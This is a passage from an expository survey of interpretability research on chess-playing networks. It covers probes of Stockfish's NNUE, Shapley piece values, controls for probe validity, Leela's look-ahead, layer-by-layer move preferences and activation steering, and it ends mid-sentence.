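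King safety has a positive weight in the regression with piece counts, which is evidence against the idea that NNUE leaves king safety entirely to the search. The weight suggests that NNUE and the classical evaluation respond to king safety in the same direction on average, though by different amounts. On this evidence, NNUE makes little use of Stockfish's king safety number in its original form. It is still unclear whether NNUE has a better method of its own.

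Pálsson suggests adjusting the formula's king safety term until a probe can read it from the network as accurately as possible. The adjusted term could include only factors that belong to king safety, or it would become a copy of the network's whole evaluation. If changing the weights of the existing factors made the probe substantially more accurate, NNUE and the formula would assess king safety in much the same way and differ mainly in how they weight each factor. If not, NNUE probably uses other factors or combines them differently.

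Researchers could also edit positions directly. For example, they could move a pawn that shields the king to a worse square, without changing the piece counts, and compare the drop in each function's score with the drop in a deep search's score. This would test what NNUE's output depends on, which neither a probe nor a regression on existing positions can do.

### What has changed since Stockfish 14.1

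Current versions of Stockfish no longer include the classical formula, so nobody can repeat this comparison inside them. Researchers could still run the old formula alongside a new network, but the network has changed a great deal. Its first layer grew from 1,024 to 3,072 numbers per side, with the same kind of input, according to Stockfish's source file *nnue architecture*. The training data also shifted towards Leela's evaluations, which weakened the network's link with the formula.

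The largest change to the input came with Stockfish 18. Its developers added "threat inputs", which mark pairs of pieces in which one attacks the other's square, as they explain in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025). The change took more than half a year to develop and made the engine about 14 Elo stronger in one test with long games. The network no longer has to infer from the pieces' squares which pieces attack which others. It still has to predict a fork like the one above, because the knight attacks nothing important until it reaches f6.

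For Stockfish 19, the developers removed redundant threat inputs and added inputs for pairs of pawns. The threat and pawn-pair inputs bring the network closer to the classical evaluation, which built its threats and pawn terms from attacks between pieces and relations between pawns. The network still learns how much each input matters. But a probe of the inputs alone, before the network computes anything, would probably detect threats much better than it could in 2023. If a newer network agreed more closely with the classical evaluation about threats, part of the reason could be that people chose similar inputs for both.

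From version 16.1 to 18, Stockfish had a second, smaller network for positions with a large difference in material. Any study of those versions has to state which network produced the scores, especially if it compares balanced positions with lopsided ones. The developers removed the small network in May 2026. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (2026) includes their example of a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side can't break through. Stockfish appeared to misjudge it because the difference in material was so large that only the small network evaluated the position.

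### Dividing a score among the pieces

More recent work on Stockfish applies Shapley values to individual pieces. Spinnato, in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, takes a single position and estimates how much each piece contributes to White's winning chances. The method first turns the engine's score in centipawns, $s$, into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,s}}$$

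A lead of one pawn for White becomes a 59 per cent chance of winning. The program removes different combinations of pieces, always keeping the two kings, and has Stockfish 17.1 evaluate what is left. A piece's Shapley value is the average change in White's chance of winning when that piece returns, over the different orders in which the pieces could return.

In one example, White has two rooks against a queen, and Stockfish considers the position equal. With only the kings on the board, White's probability is 0.5. Adding Black's queen first lowers it to 0.017, a change of −0.483. Adding the queen changes it by about −0.70 if one rook is already there, and by −0.497 if both are. The queen's contribution is the average of these three changes, −0.56. Each rook contributes +0.28, so the three pieces' contributions sum to zero.

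Unlike the usual piece values, these numbers depend on the rest of the position. A single rook with no opposing pieces already gives White a probability of about 0.98, so a second one can add almost nothing. In another position, Spinnato finds that an active white rook contributes 0.56 and a black rook hemmed in by pawns only 0.32. The active rook contributes as much as the queen did in the first example, but this does not mean that the two pieces are worth the same.

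The results reflect Stockfish's search as well as its network. Stockfish searches the original position for up to five seconds and each altered position for a tenth of a second. A piece is sometimes credited with tactics that arise only when other pieces are removed. In one position that Black is winning, a white pawn on f4 counts in Black's favour because, without it, White could give mate in several of the altered positions.

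Running the same method on the two static evaluations in Stockfish 14.1 would compare NNUE with the classical formula. It would divide each function's score among the same pieces in the same position. Removing a piece also removes its material value, so much of the agreement would again come from material. Subtracting each function's average value for that type of piece would leave the part that depends on the position, such as how much more an active rook is worth than a trapped one. King safety would show up only indirectly, in the values of the attackers and defenders, because the kings have to stay on the board. Many of the altered positions would be unlike any in NNUE's training data, so some differences could come from the network's errors on unusual positions rather than from how it evaluates ordinary ones.

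## How far a probe's score can be trusted

Pálsson and Björnsson, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), tested whether a high probe score means that a feature matters to the network. They measured how well probes could read a feature of the position from Stockfish's network, and how much weaker the engine became when its network was trained without examples of that feature. The two measurements were related, but too loosely to infer one from the other.

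### Hiding a feature from Stockfish

Researchers trained the NNUE network of Stockfish 15.1 seven times, using positions generated by Leela. They trained the regular network on all the data. For each of the other six, the training program skipped every position with a particular feature, such as only one side having both its bishops. Each network took about 12 hours to train on a single graphics card, according to Pálsson.

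Each restricted network then played 9,000 games against the regular one, with the same search. The loss in Elo was the measure of the feature's importance.

| Feature hidden in training | Score against the regular network | Elo lost |
|---|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 45.5% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 46.9% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 48.3% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
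| Only one side has a pair of knights | 48.6% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 49.0% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Five pawns stand on dark squares | 49.7% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The last feature is a decoy, which they invented because it should have no bearing on who is winning.

The study used a million positions from Lichess games to compare three kinds of probe on the network's second layer: a linear probe, a small neural network with two hidden layers, and a combination of many decision trees. The next table shows how closely three ways of using the probe's score correlated with the Elo lost.

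| Probe | Score on the regular network | Fall in score when the feature is hidden | Gain over an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

The thesis's verdict that the link is only moderate is based on the first column. The probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well, but hiding the bishop pair lowered Elo by twice as much. When Pálsson and Björnsson used the linear probe's score to predict the Elo loss for each feature from the other five, they were off by 9.6 points on average. Guessing the average loss of the other five would have given an error of 10.2, so the score barely improved the prediction. Using the fall in the neural probe's score instead reduced the error to 3.7.

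Six features are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. A rough 95 per cent interval around 0.69 runs from −0.3 to 0.96, so the small differences between the three kinds of probe mean little. The interval around 0.92 runs from 0.4 to 0.99, which at least excludes zero.

The fall in score between the regular network and one that has never seen the feature is probably a better measure than the score alone, because it excludes what a probe can read without the network having learned anything about the feature. For the less important features, the probes did about as well on both networks. A network has to pass on information about which pieces are on the board, and a probe can detect a knight pair, for example, from that information. The score fell noticeably only for the queen and the bishop pair.

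Pálsson mentions a similar result from Go. Tomlin and colleagues probed two networks, one that imitated human players and had a strength of about 1900 Elo, and one that learned from self-play and had a reported rating above 5000. The two networks' probe scores were highly correlated, and the stronger network's were only slightly higher.

The Elo measure has its own problems. A network trained without positions in which only one side had a queen still valued the queen within about half a pawn of the usual figure. It must have learned most of the queen's value from other positions, perhaps those with two queens against one. A network that gave queens no value would lose almost every game, so the 31.6 Elo measures how much those training positions add to playing strength, which is far less than knowing about queens adds. Skipping positions also removes whatever else tends to occur in them, as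 Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge, although no feature required skipping more than 14 per cent of the data.

Four of the six features depend only on which pieces are on the board. The experiment therefore mainly tests knowledge of material, and the link could be weaker or stronger for mobility or king safety.

### Reading material instead of the term

A probe may pick up something that only correlates with the term. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives an example from language, where a probe for parts of speech might rely on how common each word is. In chess, the most likely source of this error is material. If a layer contained only the piece counts, a probe for Stockfish's threats term would still do fairly well, because the side with more pieces usually makes more threats. Testing on new positions wouldn't expose the mistake, since the same correlation holds there.

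The gain over piece counts described earlier should be measured against the best prediction that piece counts allow. *Excess Separability* (2026), which is about detecting test questions that leaked into a language model's training data, compares its probes with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences. In chess, a linear prediction from piece counts would be too easy to beat. Stockfish's "winnable" term, for instance, depends non-linearly on material, so a probe could beat the linear prediction even if the layer it reads contained only material information.

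Researchers can also test the probe where the usual correlations are weaker. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, the accuracy of a probe for control of the centre fell from 77 to 73 per cent on games with shuffled starting positions.

### Probes that are too strong or too weak

A powerful enough probe could compute king safety itself and so appear to find it in a layer that only copied the board. McGrath and colleagues kept their probes simple for this reason. Their control with random numbers doesn't test for this problem, because they drew a separate number for each position, and no probe, however powerful, can predict such numbers for positions it wasn't trained on.

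Hewitt and Liang's control tasks from 2019 are a better test. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) explains that they gave each word a random label and kept it wherever the word appeared, so a powerful probe could memorize the labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. A chess version could assign a random label to each combination of the two kings' squares. If a probe learned those labels as easily as it learned king safety, we could learn little about the network from its king safety score.

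A probe can also reach high accuracy on labels that are hard to extract from the activations. For one layer of a language model, Voita and Titov found accuracies of 97.5 per cent on the real labels and 91.9 per cent on random ones. They also measured description length, which is roughly the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. It was 85 kilobits for the real labels and 470 kilobits for the random ones.

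A weak probe can instead miss information that is there, as the sparse probes did with queen captures spread over many squares. To test a linear probe on compressed information, Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then rebuild it. The network rebuilt the positions almost perfectly, so the 32 numbers had to contain nearly all the information in the position. Yet as training went on, the linear probe got worse at detecting whether White had a queen from those numbers. The neural probe followed the true trend much more closely.

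A falling linear score can therefore mean that the information has changed form rather than been lost. Pálsson connects this with the terms whose scores fall in AlphaZero's later layers. The comparison is suggestive, but AlphaZero's layers are far larger and under much less pressure to compress information. Running a stronger probe alongside the linear one helps to distinguish between the two explanations, provided the stronger probe also passes the random-label test.

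A probe sometimes scores poorly because the researcher looked for the information in the wrong form. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), linear probes on a network that played Othello got at least 20 per cent of the squares wrong. Those probes were trained to predict which discs were black, but the network represented which discs belonged to the player to move. Later work, described in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), recovered the board accurately with linear probes by labelling the discs that way. A probe for Stockfish's evaluation terms in AlphaZero could fail for the same reason if the researcher didn't flip the terms' signs when Black was to move.

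### Scores from an untrained network

The chess network in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) learned only from lists of moves. Linear probes could still read the pieces' positions from it, scoring between 0.97 and 0.998 depending on the piece, where 1 is perfect. On networks with random weights, the same probes scored between 0.47 and 0.68 for pieces and about 0.82 for empty squares. They could score this well without any training of the network because random layers scramble their input but don't erase it, and because most squares are easy to guess in some phase of the game.

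A probe score of 0.82 might be mistaken for evidence of learning if it isn't compared with an untrained network's score. But the gain over an untrained network shows only how much easier training made the information to read, not whether the network depends on it. In the Stockfish experiment, subtracting the untrained network's score did not improve the correlation with Elo.

### What the agent knows and what it does in Hex

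Another way to check a probe is to look at how the agent plays. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) did this in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* for an AlphaZero-style agent in Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of pieces. They tested nine patterns that Hex players learn. In a bridge, for example, two pieces have two possible links between them, so if the opponent blocks one, the player can use the other.

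Researchers studying Hex fitted linear probes for each pattern on 2,500 artificial boards. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way and fitted the probes again. The rearranged boards contain the same information, but the patterns no longer mean anything in Hex. Two patterns near the edge of the board were still easy to detect, so a high score for them is little evidence that the network had learned them.

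This control would be attractive in chess because shuffling the pieces leaves the piece counts unchanged. Any part of a probe's score that came from material could remain after the shuffle, and subtracting the shuffled score would remove it. But many of the shuffled boards would be impossible, with pawns on the first rank or both kings in check, and the network might not count pieces normally on them.

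Lovering and colleagues also built 100 positions per pattern to test the agent's behaviour. In most of these tests, the agent won if it answered the opponent's threat correctly and lost if it didn't. By the end of training, it could use all the patterns that help connect pieces. Its play began to improve before the probe scores did, apparently because the search found the right moves first and the network then learned them from it.

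Search can make an engine play as if its evaluation function included a term that it lacks. AlphaZero's search might find a bishop sacrifice that its value head misjudges, and a researcher would learn nothing about the evaluation function from the winning move. To test the evaluation, a researcher has to run the network without search.

Bad moves can also mislead us about what an agent represents. In a quarter of the relevant tests, the Hex agent filled a "dead" cell, one that cannot affect the result whichever player takes it. The agent may not have represented these cells as dead, and the probes also detected them less well than other patterns. But a wasted move doesn't change the result of a game that is already decided, so training does little to discourage it.

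The best layers for reading a pattern also depended on the position. They were the last layers if the pattern won the game at once, and the middle layers otherwise. A probe of one layer could therefore miss a pattern that the network represents in another. The study did not test whether the agent and the probe made mistakes on the same boards, or whether changing the network's representation changed its moves.

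### A fork detector in Maia-3

Changing the network directly gives stronger evidence, but the results are still easy to misread. Maia-3 is a chess transformer that predicts human moves, and its attention heads carry information between squares. In *fork around and find out part 2 one head does the summing*, Litman switched off the heads of one layer one at a time in 100 positions where a knight could fork the king and queen, attacking both at once. Switching off one head stopped the fork from being the network's first choice in 62 positions, while no other head affected more than 11. This made the head look like a detector for knight forks, but the experiment tested only knight moves, which was too narrow to show what the head does. When Litman tried pawn forks, the network did not rely on the head. Further tests showed that the head mainly suppresses pointless knight moves, and *Increasing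 Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) describes it the same way. The finding comes from a small version of Maia-3 with 5 million weights, and the heads that matter for a move also change with the playing strength the network is set to imitate.

### Evidence that a network uses a term

To support the claim that AlphaZero's evaluation uses Stockfish's king safety term, a probe trained on one of AlphaZero's layers should predict the term better than the best prediction from piece counts, and better than a probe trained on an untrained network. The probe should also fail on random labels. These results would establish that the layer contains the information, but *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* points out that showing the evaluation depends on it requires an intervention.

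One method is amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. It repeatedly removes from the activations whatever a linear probe uses to predict the term, until linear probes can no longer predict it. The rest of the network then runs on what is left. If the evaluation changes no more than it does after removing the same number of random directions, the network probably doesn't rely on the term in that linear form. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) uses 50 random directions as a similar control for experiments on Leela. The network may still use the term even if the effect is small, because a later layer could rebuild it from non-linear traces.

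Material can also confound this test. If the probe for king safety partly reads material, removing what it reads will damage the network's information about piece counts, and the evaluation will change even if the network doesn't use king safety. The researcher should check that piece counts are as easy to read from the network after the removal as before.

Editing the position avoids tampering with the activations, but it usually changes several terms at once. In an example from McGrath and colleagues, a queen is pinned to its king, so moving the queen out of danger would expose the king to check. Editing the activations allows a narrower change, but it may produce combinations that never arise in real positions and make the later layers behave erratically.

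If the network has learned Stockfish's king-safety term, its score should also fall by roughly the amount that term predicts when the king's shelter gets worse, with the penalty rising steeply as dangers add up. If a simple count of attackers near the king predicts the changes just as well, the network's score depends on king safety but may not use Stockfish's version of it.

No term has passed all these tests in the studies of AlphaZero and NNUE described so far. The bishop pair comes closest. When Pálsson and Björnsson hid it in training, the probe score fell, the engine played worse, and the network undervalued the second bishop. Hiding the knight pair made the network overvalue the second knight, so the effect on bishops was not just a result of training on fewer pairs. These results suggest that the regular network had learned that bishops are worth more as a pair, as the classical formula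 assumes. Nobody has yet removed that knowledge from the trained network's activations to see whether its score changes by a similar amount.

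## Leela Chess Zero: look-ahead and changing preferences from layer to layer

Leela's network, like AlphaZero's, accounts for future moves that Stockfish's classical evaluation leaves to the search. When researchers disturbed its activations for a square that a piece would reach only on a later turn, the network often stopped favouring the right move. Later work tracked the network's choice of move through all 15 layers and found, using Stockfish's terms, that the early layers favour attacking moves and the last ones favour safe moves.

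### Future moves in the activations

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a transformer version of Leela with roughly 100 million weights, running it without search. The network keeps 768 activations for each of the 64 squares, and its attention heads carry information between squares. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the third move of a line is the next turn of the player who made the first.

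The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess, each with a single winning move, and kept the 22,500 that this network solved and a smaller Leela network did not. In one puzzle, White puts a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives mate on h4.

For each puzzle, Jenner's team also made a slightly altered position, for example by adding or removing a piece. They picked changes that affected the large network's output but barely affected the small one's. Then they ran the large network on the original puzzle, replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position, and ran the remaining layers. This technique, activation patching, tests whether the output depends on what the network stores at that square.

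Patching layer 10 at the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the right move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50 per cent into 13. Patching the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's square and the altered squares, lowered them by only 0.55, enough to turn 50 per cent into 37. In the example, then, the network's choice of the knight move depends on what it has stored about h4.

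One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, often carries this information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Jenner and colleagues set that link, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero. This lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 links to zero together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. The researchers identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks among the network's 360 heads. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could help work out what the rook will attack from its new square. To test this, the researchers took puzzles that continue past the third move and cut the links leading out of that square in the heads for the piece that moved. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles.

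A probe given the first move's square predicted the third move's square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random weights. Jenner and colleagues report that their results also hold for the value head, so information about later moves reaches the network's evaluation as well as its choice of move.

They chose these puzzles because look-ahead should help with them, but the selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the chosen puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the first move has just reached, compared with 47 per cent of the original set. The effects are weaker in the remaining puzzles. Jenner also has the informal impression that the mechanisms are much less common in random positions, and much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones.

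### Look-ahead or pattern recognition

Jenner made that remark while discussing a forum post also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, which distinguishes look-ahead from search. A network looks ahead if it represents later moves in one promising line and uses them to choose the first move. Search would also require it to compare several lines, which the 2024 experiments did not test.

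A commenter objected that even the term "look-ahead" overstates the findings. The network may have learned that a knight move to g6 tends to win when the king stands on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training it would learn the exceptions, such as a black bishop that can drop back to h6 and block the mate. Such a network would also rely on information about whether h4 is free for the rook, so disturbing h4 would impair it as much as a network that looks ahead. In the commenter's view, the experiments show that the network contains the information, but not how it obtained it.

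The commenter proposed distinguishing look-ahead from memorised patterns by training a network to choose moves and to predict forced mates, but leaving one type of mate out of the examples for the second task. A network that works through its own moves should still predict that mate, because it can choose the moves and assess the final position. If the network has only memorised which patterns lead to mate, it should miss it.

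Jenner replied that the two descriptions are ends of a continuous range. A network could learn the knight move for those exact squares, for the mirrored position too, for every rook mate along the h-file, or for every rook mate anywhere. Each step makes the rule more general, but no single step turns it into an algorithm. Jenner would place Leela somewhere in the middle, mainly because the same attention heads work across many different positions. Jenner also expected the proposed test might not separate the two cases. If both tasks share most of the network, the network could recognise a narrow type of mate without having seen it labelled.

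The dispute affects how to describe the difference between Leela and Stockfish more than whether there is one. If Leela's network recognises patterns, it resembles a static evaluation with an enormous number of very specific terms, but if it works through moves, its layers do part of what Stockfish does through search. Either way, it differs from the classical formula, which has no term that rewards a knight sacrifice because a rook will then give mate on h4.

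### Longer lines and competing moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extends the experiments to puzzles of five and seven moves. Patching the fifth move's square affected the network's choice of first move in most types of five-move puzzle. Probes for the seventh move's square were not accurate, but they did better than probes on a network with random weights.

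The head in layer 12 responds to how the squares in a line relate to each other. It is most active when the player moves a piece, the opponent captures it on its new square, and the player then moves somewhere else. It does not respond when the player recaptures on that square. The same pattern holds for moves one to three, three to five and five to seven, which is hard to explain if the network has memorised each combination separately. However, this head matters most in lines that end in mate, while another head in the same layer matters more in other lines. A general search procedure would not need separate heads for the two kinds of line.

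Cruz also tested whether the network compares different lines, using 609 puzzles with two first moves that it considered about equally good. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. The network's processing of one line therefore affects whether it chooses the other, which Jenner's team had not tested. But the square of the opponent's reply never had much direct effect when it differed from the other squares in the line. Probes could read those replies, so the network may use them indirectly, but a search through the opponent's best replies should depend on them heavily. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

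Lin, Jin and colleagues examined BT4, a newer Leela network, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). They trained substitutes for its layers that do nearly the same calculations using thousands of separate features, only 30 of which are active on any one square. Some features have a simple chess meaning. One marks the squares that an enemy rook defends along its rank, another marks squares where the enemy queen threatens mate, and one in the last layer is active across the board when the network evaluates the position as nearly won.

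Researchers found that the network's top two moves in a position depend on mostly different features. They compared the hundred most influential features for each move, and on average 7 per cent of the combined set appeared in both lists. The average fell to 1.6 per cent where the network rated one move clearly above the other. This could mean that the network works out candidate moves side by side. But part of the separation comes from its design, because the policy head scores each move from the activations on the squares where the move starts and ends. When both moves started on the same square, the overlap rose to 13.7 per cent.

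In one position from this study, White can mate in one move by taking on h7 with the queen. BT4 assigns that move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. When Lin and colleagues switched off a feature that only marks White's own pawn on g2, the probability of the mating move rose to 90.6 per cent. They think the network gives too much weight to defence in this position, partly because of the pawn on g2.

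A procedure that tried the queen move and checked Black's replies would find mate whether or not the pawn stood on g2. So in this position at least, general considerations about safety outweigh a concrete calculation one move deep. Such failures are rare. BT4 solves 99.6 per cent of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7 per cent of mate-in-five puzzles. The substitutes also copy the layers imperfectly, so the explanation may omit some of what the network does.

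### Playing strength at each layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used the logit lens to follow the choice of move through the same network Jenner's team used. This technique feeds a middle layer's activations directly to the output stage, skipping the later layers. They extended the work in 2026 in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, and the results here come from that version. The network's layers are numbered from 0 to 14, so layer 13 is the second to last.

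Each layer has an attention part and a second part that processes each square separately. Both update the activations $h$ in the same way:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \text{norm}\left(\alpha h + f(h)\right)$$

Here $f$ is what the part computes, $\alpha$ is a constant of about 2.34, and norm is a rescaling step with learned weights. To read the move choice after layer 5, the researchers set $f$ to zero in every later layer, keep the rescaling weights, and pass the result to the policy head. They also drop the constants that the later layers would add, though keeping them changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

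They then had versions of the network based on different layers play each other. Each version always chose its most probable move, and each pair played 400 games from 200 openings.

| Where the policy head reads the activations | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Whole network | 2268 |

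About 60 per cent of the gain in playing strength comes in the last three layers, while the six layers from 6 to 11 add only 124 points. The middle layers may still be preparing information, such as the later moves in a line, that the policy head can use only after a later layer has moved it to the right square. The attention head that moves it is in layer 12, where playing strength starts to climb steeply. The pattern also fits McGrath and colleagues' suggestion that AlphaZero's later layers mainly choose moves.

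Playing strength rises fairly smoothly, but the choice of move does not. In early layers, the ranking of the legal moves is typically slightly opposed to the final ranking, and the two stay only weakly related until about layer 12. In one puzzle, Black wins by giving check with a knight on g3. White takes the knight with the h-pawn, and Black's rook gives mate on h6. These are the probabilities for three first moves:

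| Black's first move | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to g3, the solution | 27% | 25% | 28% | 49% | 88% |
| Queen to g1, which loses the queen | 23% | 47% | 3% | 2% | 0.3% |
| Rook to h6 | 3% | 10% | 52% | 10% | 0.2% |

At layer 12 the network's top choice is a rook move that should be played one turn later, when it would give mate. Perhaps the network has found the right square for the rook but hasn't yet connected it to the sacrifice that must come first. A single puzzle can't establish this, and the rook move also makes sense on its own because it creates threats along the h-file.

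The lens applies the policy head to earlier layers, but the head was trained only on the last layer's activations, so a poor move at layer 5 may mean that the head decodes that layer incorrectly. The steady rise in Elo suggests that it decodes the middle layers reasonably well, but some of the odd preferences in early layers could come from this mismatch.

### Puzzles that the network solves and then loses

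In some puzzles, the network favours the right move at a middle layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles and also found them in four other Leela networks. For closer study, they collected 8,648 difficult ones from the Lichess database. They kept only puzzles in which, once the first move has been played for it, the network gives each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent and so can complete the winning line.

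The network still represents the later moves in these puzzles. Patching the third move's square had a clear effect in 85.9 per cent of those tested, and a probe could identify that square with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. The researchers then cut the link in layer 12 in the puzzles where patching had this effect and layer 13 still ranked the right move first. The right move lost first place in 29.9 per cent of them, compared with 9.8 per cent when they cut all of that head's other links. Information about later moves therefore helps produce some of the correct answers that the last layer then replaces.

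In 98.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, where the network finds the right first move in an earlier layer but later rejects it, that move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice. In 68.3 per cent, the network finally chooses a quiet move. The team therefore suspected that the last layers favour safety.

### How Stockfish's terms change from layer to layer

They tested the idea with the terms of Stockfish 8, the version that McGrath's team had used for AlphaZero. But where the AlphaZero probes asked whether a layer contains a term, Sandmann and colleagues asked whether the moves a layer favours would raise or lower it. Let $c(s)$ be the value of a term in position $s$, and let $s_m$ be the position after move $m$. The move changes the term by

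$$\Delta c_m = c(s_m) - c(s)$$

and a layer's preference for the term is the average change, weighted by the probability $\pi_\ell(m)$ that layer $\ell$ gives to each legal move:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\, \Delta c_m$$

In an invented position, White considers only two moves. A knight sacrifice makes Black's king 60 centipawns more vulnerable and increases Black's threats by 80. A quiet king move leaves Black's king as it was and reduces Black's threats by 10. If a layer gives the sacrifice a probability of 0.7, its moves make Black's king 42 centipawns more vulnerable on average and increase Black's threats by 53. If a later layer gives the sacrifice a probability of only 0.2, these averages fall to 12 and 8. By this measure, the later layer prefers safety much more strongly, but the calculation doesn't require the layer to contain a number for king vulnerability or threats.

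Sandmann's team calculated these averages over 10,000 positions from games between chess engines. In early and middle layers, the favoured moves do more to endanger the opponent's king and create threats than to protect the player's own side. From about layer 11 on, the preference for attack weakens, while the preference for king safety and for reducing the opponent's threats grows. Most other terms follow a similar pattern, swinging widely up to layer 5, changing little from layers 6 to 10, and then steadily rising or falling.

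Material dominates Stockfish's total in these measurements, so a layer's preference for a higher total is largely a preference for moves that win material and provides little evidence about its positional judgement. The researchers therefore also tracked the total without material. Material can also affect the preferences for single terms, because those measurements do not hold it fixed. Capturing an attacking piece both wins material and reduces the opponent's threats, so a layer that only favoured captures would also appear to favour safety. Recomputing the averages over non-capturing moves would remove most of this overlap.

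The sizes of the preferences for different terms are not comparable, because many terms are zero wherever they don't apply, which pulls their averages towards zero. The passed-pawn term, for example, is zero in a position with no passed pawns. The trend in each preference across layers is more informative than its size.

Stockfish's terms are also only proxies for whatever the network uses, and the measure covers just one move. When a player offers a knight, the piece counts don't change until the opponent takes it. Until then, the offer appears mainly as a threat by the opponent, because the threats term includes hanging pieces. A preference against opponent threats can therefore be largely a preference against leaving pieces where the opponent can capture them, even if the next move would justify it.

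The shift toward safety may have a simpler explanation. Weak players make threats and leave their own pieces hanging, and the early layers play at around 600 to 1000 Elo. A network that improves from layer to layer would leave fewer pieces to be taken, so its preference for safety would rise even if it never evaluated safety directly. Comparing the layers with separate networks of the same strength would show how much of the shift comes from playing better. In the steering experiment, weakening the preference helps the network solve puzzles, which is some evidence that the preference also has an effect of its own.

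### Steering against the opponent's threats

For each term and layer, Sandmann and colleagues worked out how a small change in the activations would alter the whole network's preference for the term. They averaged the result over the squares of 10,000 ordinary positions and scaled it to length 1, which gave one direction $v$ with 768 numbers. Then they added this direction to the activations on every square:

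$$h' = h + \alpha\, \bar{n}\, v$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push, and $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the activations on a square in that layer. A strength of −0.5 is a large intervention because it adds a vector half as long as the average activation.

They tried every term at every layer on 10,000 puzzles of varying difficulty. To avoid overstating the benefit, they chose the strength on a random half of the puzzles, measured the result on the other half, and repeated this 200 times.

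| Change to the network | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 88.6% |
| Less concern about the opponent's threats, layer 13 | 92.4% |
| More interest in a vulnerable enemy king, layer 2 (best strength on all puzzles) | 92.1% |
| Less concern about one's own king, layer 13 | 90.9% |

At a strength of −0.5, steering against the opponent's threats in layer 13 let the network solve 519 puzzles it had failed before, but made it fail 129 it had solved. The researchers then applied the same setting to the separate set of forgotten puzzles, which they had not used to choose it. After they removed the few puzzles that both sets shared, the setting recovered 71.7 per cent. Fifty random directions tested the same way helped far less.

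When the intervention at layer 2 recovered a forgotten puzzle, the probability of the right move hardly changed in the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds came in the final layer. The intervention seems to reduce how much the final layer lowers the move's probability more than it helps earlier layers raise it.

This is causal evidence that a preference for safe moves makes the network miss some correct answers, but it does not show that the network contains Stockfish's threats term. The researchers calculated the term with Stockfish's code and searched for a direction that makes the output favour moves that score lower or higher on it. They could have found such a direction for almost any property that distinguishes moves, including ones the network never computes.

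The direction might simply promote captures, checks and sacrifices. To check this, Sandmann's team measured how well each term separates such moves from other candidates. Terms that separate them better tend to work better for steering, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But the term for the opponent's threats works considerably better than this relationship predicts, by a wider margin than any of the other 30 terms. Something about risk seems to matter beyond the type of move, though the check does not show whether the network measures that risk as Stockfish does.

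The steered network solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering does more than restore answers that the last layer had rejected. But puzzles reward bold play far more often than ordinary games do. A network that always favoured bold play might do worse in normal positions, where a piece left hanging is usually lost. Playing the steered network against the original would test this.

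The steering and the other causal tests used a single network. Lin's position with the missed mate comes from a newer network and supports the same conclusion, because switching off a defensive consideration restored the correct move. But it is only one position, and Sandmann's team has not yet explained how their own network produces its preference for safety.

### Which output is the network's evaluation

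The policy head misses the right move in every forgotten puzzle, yet the value head seems to know better. When Sandmann and colleagues compared the positions that different moves lead to, the value head preferred the one after the right move in 97.0 per cent of these puzzles. This looks like a contradiction between the two heads, but they were judging different positions. Given the puzzle position itself, the value head doesn't see the win either:

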